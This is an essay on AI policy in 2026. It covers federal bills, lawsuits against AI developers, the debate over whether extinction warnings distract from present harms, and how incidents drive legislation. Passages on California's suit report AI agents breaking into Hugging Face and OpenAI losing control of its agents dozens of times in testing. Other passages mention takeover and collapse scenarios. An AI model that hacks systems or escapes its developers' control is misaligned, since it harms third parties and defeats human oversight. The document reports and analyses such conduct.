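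The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two other proposals and finds that none of the three would override stronger state laws. It calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Obernolte has not formally backed the revised bill, so Trahan may have lost Republican support by making the change.

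All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when the government steps in and who does the testing.

| Proposal | What triggers government action | Who tests the models | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | A model that the government finds too dangerous | Independent organisations | Undergo evaluation, but meet no binding federal safety standards |
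| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Any release of an advanced model | Independent organisations | Get approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Use of a model inside the company as well as its release | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government safety standards, and accept liability for unintended actions that their models take against third parties |

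Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep people meaningfully in charge of research. In effect, the center could ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties for violations and emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, so they would not apply until July 2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

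None of the three proposals is law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Democrats will control Congress from January, but Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals, and any bill that passed would need President Trump's signature.

The White House has acted without a new statute. According to Hashim and colleagues, Schiff's bill would in effect make the administration's current approach to approving models permanent, and Trump's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A president can quickly impose such requirements or drop those of a predecessor.

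### What a court needs before it can act

A legislature can take up any subject, but a court has to wait for someone to bring a case. That person normally has to show an injury, connect it to something the defendant did, identify a legal duty the defendant broke, and ask for a remedy the court can provide.

A lawsuit over a death can meet these requirements, though not easily. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn him away from his family and helped him plan his death. Nobody disputes their loss, and they have the messages he exchanged with the chatbot. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Their legal claims are familiar, including that OpenAI sold a defective product and failed to warn of its dangers. If they win, a jury can award damages that OpenAI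 can pay.

The hard part of these lawsuits is proving causation. OpenAI answered that Raine had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards. To prove causation in California, his parents must show that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in his death, not that ChatGPT was the only cause. Many such cases may never reach a jury. Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google was settled in January 2026, with no finding on what caused her son's death.

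On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, brought a different kind of case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They asked a San Francisco court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and from letting AI independently conduct or direct research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

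People who sue in US federal court must first establish standing. They must show an actual or imminent injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a ruling could remedy. Being worried as a citizen is not enough. The Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in 2021, in a case against the credit-reporting company TransUnion, which had wrongly marked thousands of customers as possible terrorists. The court let 1,853 of them claim damages because TransUnion had sent their files to other businesses. Another 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had kept their files internal and they had faced only a risk that it would send them.

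By that reasoning, someone who fears an AI catastrophe has no claim for damages until it happens. People can ask a federal court for an order against a future harm, but only if the danger is imminent and substantial. A judge would have trouble calling a catastrophe imminent when well-informed forecasters put its probability this century at anywhere from 0.12% to 20%. Spending money on precautions does not help either. In 2013, the Supreme Court rejected a suit by lawyers and human rights groups who had paid to protect themselves against government surveillance, because they could not show that the surveillance was certain to happen.

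The nonprofits avoided these rulings by suing in state court under California's Unfair Competition Law. A private claimant under that law must have lost money or property, but the California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the four groups make this kind of claim, saying they had to take resources away from other planned work. They may so be able to get into court without showing that AI has physically hurt anyone.

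Connecting that injury to a future catastrophe is much harder. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) starts with past incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Investigators can trace such incidents to particular models, but none came close to causing mass death.

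As evidence of the larger danger, the nonprofits quote the defendants' own leaders, including Sam Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". A company cannot easily dismiss its own chief executive as an alarmist. But Amodei's words could cover outcomes far short of extinction, and an estimate by the head of Anthropic proves little about Meta. A judge would also have to decide how much weight to give a probability that nobody has a reliable way to estimate.

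Then there is the question of what the companies did that was unlawful. No US statute forbids anyone to build superintelligence. The nonprofits argue that California's general ban on unlawful and unfair business practices already does. Bot Mutiny lists the five practices they object to:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental work
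- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers may be unable to contain

Hacking is already a crime, so a court could act on the hacking without making new law. A ban on developing "more capable" systems would require a judge to define capability, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed on a definition. California courts can also decline an unfair competition case if deciding it would mean setting complex economic policy, as halting an industry surely would.

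The nonprofits are asking for a court order rather than money, and if they are right, no sum could make up for the harm. Their complaint cites a November securities filing in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite.

Companies can also be sued for slowing down. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that the companies broke competition law when they publicly agreed to "pace the frontier". The users would have to prove that there was an agreement, but they would not have to predict a catastrophe, because the injury they allege is the ordinary one of customers getting a worse product or paying more for it. Competition law therefore makes it easier to bring a complaint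 that AI companies are moving too slowly than one that they are moving too fast.

### Suing over present harm to limit future models

State attorneys general can sue more easily because the law authorises them to act on the public's behalf. Consumer protection statutes let them challenge both what a company said about a product and what the product did.

On 14 October 2026, eight U.S. states sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). To win on the claim that OpenAI misled consumers, a state has to prove that the company's assurances were misleading, but not that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

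This approach has already won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also attracts politicians who are usually wary of regulation. Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans. Their coalition is still small compared with the 42 attorneys general who joined the litigation against Meta in 2023.

The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They are also seeking an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September it also asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending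 in mid-November.

Harm to children has therefore given states a way to ask for limits on extreme risks. Courts may not grant much of what they ask for, because judges normally fit an order to the wrong a claimant has proved. If OpenAI misled parents about a chatbot, a court could readily order changes to the chatbot or the advertising, but it would need a much stronger reason to take control of OpenAI's research.

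California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, which AI research itself caused. The break-in has an identifiable victim, and OpenAI itself announced the cause. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A court that accepts this argument can treat a loss of control as ordinary corporate carelessness, without deciding whether AI could ever threaten humanity.

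Bonta brought the case under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, both much older than modern AI. SB 53 is harder to classify as a law about past or future harm. It lists loss of control among the critical incidents that developers must report, but only where someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

The fines under the older laws could be small. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and Bonta says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000. The maximum would be far higher if the court instead counted every customer who relied on a misleading promise, as it might. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after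 the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the break-in.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also using its consumer protection powers. It subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and other matters (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

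Federal law lets the FTC act against a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial harm to consumers, so it does not have to wait for an injury. It must also show that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm and that the benefits do not outweigh it. It could probably meet these tests for a data breach. For a catastrophe, it would face the same dispute over probabilities as any other part of government, and it would have to weigh an uncertain loss against benefits that people already enjoy.

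### Laws on present harm that stalled

Laws against harm that has already happened can fail too. In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law against discrimination by AI. Companies that made or used AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it took effect, they replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and mainly requires companies to tell people when AI plays a part in such a decision, and to explain decisions that go against them.

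The EU has retreated in a similar way. The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. In Europe, therefore, developers had legal duties on extreme risks more than two years before employers will have duties on biased hiring software.

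That order makes more sense given who is harmed and who pays for regulation. A rejected applicant rarely learns that software was to blame, so few victims come forward to demand a law. Such a law would cost thousands of employers, banks and hospitals money, and they can all lobby against it. The EU's duties on extreme risks apply to only a handful of companies, most of them foreign.

Harm with visible victims does not always lead to a law. The US Senate passed a bill in July 2024 to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. In October 2026, a House Democrat was still circulating a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic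 risks on the same day, so both kinds of proposal were at about the same early stage.

Child protection has done better than most causes. When Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, he criticised Colorado's law and told the Justice Department to challenge others in court. He also called for a federal law to override state rules, except those that protect children.

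Even when harm has already happened, the choice of remedy can affect whether a bill becomes law. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, which relies on warnings and crisis plans, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that dealt with the same victims and evidence. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, among other dangers. Newsom feared that this could amount to a ban on children's use of such products.

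He had made the same choice between SB 53 and SB 1047, and legislators in New York and Colorado also removed the strictest duty from their laws and kept the disclosure rules. The apparent preference for acting on past harm is therefore partly a preference for remedies that burden companies less. The Take It Down Act is the exception, since it bans certain conduct outright and punishes it with prison. Congress could describe the forbidden conduct in a sentence, and no large industry depended on that conduct.

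## Does attention to extreme risks take attention away from present harms?

Some critics think governments would have done more about harm that has already happened if scientists and executives had talked less about extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the fullest case for this distraction argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argue that a government passes only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and money spent on one danger isn't available for another. People also take cues from each other about what to worry about, so one subject can crowd out the rest without anyone intending it. If preventing extinction becomes a "global priority", as the 2023 statement asked, something else has to become a lower priority.

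Richards and colleagues think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, though they support some research on the risk. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a hostile system would first need a fully automated economy, and people could intervene at many points before one existed. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid strike, on which governments spend little because problems such as climate change are more urgent.

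The argument that extreme risks distract from present harms depends heavily on how likely someone thinks those risks are. Attention is misplaced only if the danger deserves less of it, so someone who puts the risk at 10% would call a shift of attention towards it overdue. Two people could agree on how many hours legislators had spent on each subject and still disagree about whether extreme risks had been a distraction.

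Critics also ask who benefits from attention to extreme risks. A company can more easily accept rules for a superintelligence it hasn't built than rules for the chatbot it already sells. In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, encourages investment in tech companies and weakens the case for regulating them. According to *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson suspected that the extinction statement was really about slowing or misdirecting the EU's AI Act.

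The argument returned in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) described talk of existential risk as a highly convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. Lennard also found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

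### Testing the argument's premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned the versions they found in the media into a formal argument. Its main premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment
- it lets executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future
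- it leads politicians to write laws about future systems

The argument then assumes that these effects draw effort away from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues found little support for these claims. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry about extreme risks. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the dangers. As for politicians, California's Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks.

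They also doubt that attention is zero-sum, because someone who starts worrying about one danger from AI may become more interested in the others. But they hold the two sides to different standards. They reject the critics' claims because the critics haven't proved cause and effect, yet they cite steady search interest in AI ethics as evidence against distraction. That interest might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

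### Three experiments with news headlines

An experiment can deal with that problem by comparing people who have just read about extinction with people who haven't. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three such experiments online, with 10,800 participants in total, and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

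In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about its immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing would be equally dramatic on every topic.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests.

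| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. In February, the headlines slightly increased that concern. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

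The result that comes closest to showing a distraction is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051). It may well be a fluke, because the larger June experiment found no such drop. The researchers had also registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance at that threshold before any correction.

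The design is less suited to testing the claim about scarcity. Participants rated each risk on its own scale, so they could rate both highly, whereas a legislator with limited time has to choose. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than months of news coverage. Hoes summarized the result cautiously in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

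### Legislators' time, funding and media space

The evidence on government action is patchy, but most of it suggests that attention to extreme risks has not taken attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the 2023 expert statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and it dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as more extreme risks. US states have since passed far more laws on deepfakes than on catastrophic AI risks.

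Funding for work on present harms also continued. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, at the height of the argument about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

International meetings fit the distraction argument better. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the summit, later stopped covering bias, so governments that rely on it learn less about a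 well-documented harm.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. The paper adds an objection from the point of view of poorer countries, that wealthy people in the global North can worry about future suffering while ignoring people who are suffering now.

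Warnings about extinction can dominate the news for a while. A post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk above 10% and had 37 million views within days, but nobody can tell what its readers would otherwise have looked at. Five weeks later, eight states sued OpenAI over present harms, so the publicity had not stopped officials from pursuing them.

None of this shows how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings. Suppose a committee spent two days a year on AI before ChatGPT, both on present harms, and ten days a year afterwards, six on present harms and four on extreme risks. Its time on present harms tripled, but critics of the warnings could say that without them it would have spent all ten days on present harms. Their opponents could reply that it would have spent only six days on AI, so the warnings took no time away from present harms.

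### Could the same rules serve both aims?

Brauner and Chan, who had helped to write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that extreme risks and present harms have common causes. If one law can reduce both, it matters less how legislators divide their time.

One cause is that developers can't reliably make AI do what they intend. A US health system used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm estimated need from past spending. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan trace the fear that a much more capable system will pursue the wrong goal to the same difficulty. Another cause is pressure to use AI before anyone has checked it properly. The Dutch tax authority, seeking efficiency, relied on AI risk profiles and wrongly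 accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, which pushed them into poverty.

They propose four measures:

- democratic oversight of computing power and data
- independent audits
- human oversight of critical decisions, with no lethal autonomous weapons
- more money for safety and research on social effects

Auditors have already found bias in facial recognition and might one day catch an AI system copying itself. Checking for bias involves comparing error rates between groups of people, while checking for self-copying requires a secure test network and different skills. The same law could authorise both audits, but someone would still have to divide the budget between them.

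The legal scholars Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) make a similar case in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They recommend oversight from design through changes made after release. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can reveal both abusive language and dangerous knowledge. They also think getting AI onto the agenda is the hard part, and that legislators can later amend an existing law to cover new dangers. Infighting among people who want regulation makes that first step harder.

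This works best for broad laws. The frontier laws in California and New York cover only developers of extremely large models, while a biased hiring tool or an app for making sexual deepfakes can run on a much smaller one. A legislature would still have to pass a separate law for these harms.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, also recommends dealing with both extreme risks and present harms, but thinks critics forget that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every ten million flights, and Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to humanity. By that standard, even most sceptics' estimates of extreme AI risk are high enough to deserve attention, but the principle doesn't determine how to divide attention between that risk and the people AI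 is already hurting.

### When small harms add up

Present and extreme harms would be less distinct if one could grow into the other. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

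Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that does not require superintelligence. Fake media has made rational public debate almost impossible, household devices are full of security holes, and surveillance has worn away trust in government. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, people riot, and disinformation stops them from cooperating. Governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

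One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that damage spreads fast, but also that societies can recover from a worldwide shock.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it shows the need to monitor how harms combine and to look for early signs of instability. But Kasirzadeh doesn't say how much damage would be too much, and proposes computer simulations as a next step. Until someone identifies that threshold, almost any present harm could count as contributing to extinction, so the idea gives a government little help in choosing among them.

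Work on disinformation or weak cybersecurity may also reduce extreme risk. Someone who expects a decisive catastrophe could still think this work does little to reduce the main danger.

### Measures that help with one and hinder the other

Efforts to reduce extreme risks and present harms can conflict over whether to limit the publication of model weights and training data. Richards and colleagues accept that such limits make sense if the goal is to stop an AI from spreading beyond human control, but warn that the limits could hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies. A researcher checking a model for bias can learn much more from the model and its data than from the company's description of them. But people worried about sexual deepfakes may also want limits, since open models make the fakes harder to trace.

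Monitoring conflicts with privacy. To catch a customer planning a biological attack, a company has to scan conversations, including many about people's health or politics. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes surveillance among the harms that build towards collapse, so even someone worried only about extinction might hesitate to support monitoring.

In other cases the measures compete for staff and money without conflicting. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing biased and abusive material from training data might reduce present harm but seem useless to someone worried about losing control of a future system. Pausing development of stronger models would leave today's chatbots and hiring software on sale, and companies might move engineers from building new models to selling existing ones.

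Governments face the same problem when they organize oversight of AI. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control, much like the system for limiting nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks call for many bodies that watch different parts of society and share what they find. Kasirzadeh would combine the two approaches, but a government that can hire only 50 AI specialists would still have to decide how many should inspect frontier laboratories and how many should help the agencies that oversee employers, banks and hospitals.

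### Companies that warn while they sell

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026. Critics on the left and right wondered what the companies stood to gain. Troy Downing, a Republican congressman and former research scientist, pointed out that any of the executives could stop work in their own company, so "there's something else going on there". *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reports that his colleague Brad Knott was wary of big businesses that want government to suppress their competitors. Knott fears the companies will get the regulation they ask for, while Lennard fears they will escape scrutiny for present harms.

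*'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (정, 2026) draws on a *Wall Street Journal* analysis to explain how AI companies could gain commercially from a slowdown. A slower race would cut the enormous cost of training new models while companies kept earning money from existing ones, which would help any company about to sell shares. Strict safety rules could also keep out start-ups. Anthropic was preparing to go public while it called for a slowdown. OpenAI gave safety as its reason for delaying its own listing, but the *New York Times* had reported in June that it was already considering a delay because of its valuation.

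David Sacks, the president's adviser, said companies that thought superintelligence too dangerous could simply agree not to build it. That is harder than he suggested, because customers have since sued several of them for allegedly agreeing to slow down.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) proposed a stricter test of sincerity. It said that industry leaders who believed current systems or their immediate successors might wipe out humanity should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. Few people could pass that test, but an executive who fails it isn't necessarily dishonest. They may fear systems that are still years away, or believe that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

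There is better evidence that many insiders mean what they say. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in September that colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that "this is not a marketing stunt". Hubinger confirmed this. Marcus (2026), who had signed the 2023 pause letter, accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that many of them are sincere, but thinks their warnings have done harm by making AI companies richer and more powerful. He writes that investors put in billions more every time insiders predict that AI will kill us all.

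It is hard to tell whether warnings attract investment. Lennard notes that AI shares fell during the September alarm. Two months later, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest IPO ever. Investors may have been drawn by the warnings, or just by what Anthropic's models could do.

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story. The industry has spread it, but Turing and Wiener had the same fear long before there were AI companies. Brauner and Chan add that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics who did not work for industry.

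### Critics with interests of their own

People who play down extreme risks can also have a commercial interest in doing so. Days after the laboratories called for a slowdown, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips they train on, argued for running "as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the fullest version of the distraction argument, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg made a similar argument as Meta's president of global affairs, when the company had a strong interest in being free to publish its model weights.

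The philosophical reply has such ties too. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and his co-author Carina Prunkl was a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*.

Interests like these affect how much anyone learns from hearing an argument, though they don't make the argument wrong. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If a scientist with no stake in the matter would warn of it 80% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it isn't, a warning should raise the legislator's estimate to about 31%. If an executive would give the same warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real, because it brings in investors, the estimate should stay at 10%. By the same reasoning, Huang's reassurance should hardly lower it.

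Price objects that this easily turns into dismissing the people who give the warnings, and criticises *Nature* for impugning scientists' motives. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA officials openly disdained the engineers' warnings. Price thinks institutions should filter out attacks on a person's character unless they bear on whether the advice is credible. The engineers had little to gain by speaking up, because their employer wanted to please NASA. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak openly about AI's dangers, also had little to gain. An AI executive's motives are more relevant, although outsiders can check some of the executive's claims without having to trust them.

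Distrust can block agreement even when both sides accept the same estimates. Sætra and Danaher suggest that both sides plot AI's risks on a chart of likelihood and impact. Extinction might be rated low in likelihood and very high in impact, and discrimination very high in likelihood and lower in impact. A company could then accept some risks for now and act on others. But they doubt that the fiercest critics would take part, because those critics believe that even discussing extinction gives power to the wrong people. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people worried about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harm. Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of AI companies, and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the preoccupation with extinction to an ideology with roots in eugenics.

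Such critics might still join the other side in supporting algorithm audits or a ban on military uses of AI, though Sætra and Danaher think the chance is perhaps slim. Licensing is harder to agree on, because someone who distrusts the companies will see a licence as protection for whoever already has one. In Congress, Downing and Jay Obernolte, who belong to the same party, disagreed about the same break-ins by AI agents. Downing saw "a false sense of urgency", while Obernolte called the break-ins warning shots and wanted Congress to act as soon as it could.

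## Can a serious incident turn a warning into law?

Legislatures sometimes ignore a danger for years, then pass a law within months of an incident that makes it visible. Obernolte was hoping for this when he called the break-ins of 2026 warning shots. Political scientists have studied why governments wait and what allows them to move quickly when they do act.

### Why prevention wins few votes

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US federal spending on natural disasters with how people then voted in more than 3,000 counties, across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they totalled relief spending, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness spending, such as flood control, over the three years before an election. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings and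 each county's previous vote.

The president's party did better where the government had spent more on disaster relief. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

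The $15 is an average for projects governments chose to fund, presumably the most urgent ones, so further spending would probably return less per dollar. But even a third of that return would have justified a larger budget.

Part of the explanation may be that voters can't easily see the benefit of successful prevention. Suppose a river has a 5% chance of flooding a town each year, and a president pays for a levee. Even without the levee, there is an 81% chance that no flood would come during a four-year term, so voters can hardly tell whether it made a difference. The benefit of relief is easier to see, because families receive a cheque after the flood.

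Voters may even care more about cheques than about the rescue itself. When Healy and Malhotra separated payments to individuals from relief that benefited everyone, such as clearing debris, only the payments won votes. They couldn't tell whether voters would also reward payments to individuals for preparedness, because the government spent so little on them.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about preventing disasters. In their 2021 and 2023 surveys, large majorities of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if that meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Real ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

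Both results can be right, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not opinions. People may want a levee without knowing who paid for it, whereas survey respondents learn what each candidate did. Gilens and colleagues suggest that the news covers relief more than prevention, and that politicians don't publicise prevention because they underestimate how much voters want it. A politician who acts early on AI may therefore have more support than it seems, but has to find a way to show voters that acting early prevented a disaster.

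A disaster elsewhere can briefly make it possible to turn a warning into law. In January 2005, experts called flood defences in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the next year 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood defences. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there put flood protection first. Comparing the surveys exaggerates the decline because the second asked for only one priority, but Healy and Malhotra are probably right that even Katrina changed people's priorities only temporarily.

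### How an incident opens a window

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of such moments in 1984. He argued that major policy change needs three things at once: a problem that people are paying attention to, a workable solution, and politicians with a reason to adopt it. He called them streams because each usually develops independently. Experts may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power is interested, and a new government may want to act but have no proposal ready. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens. Elections and changes in the public mood can help to open one, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026).

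Thomas Birkland studied how disasters create opportunities for policy change. In his account, a focusing event is sudden, rare and harmful, and the public learns of it at about the same time as officials do, so officials cannot easily keep it off the agenda. People who already wanted change gain a vivid example, and others join them. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a later article on the idea, adds that such events can reveal possible future harm as well as damage already done, and that they work differently across policy areas.

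Many opportunities to pass a law arise, but most end before anyone can use them. Public attention rarely lasts long enough for anyone to design a law from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts to another problem first, so advocates need to have a solution ready.

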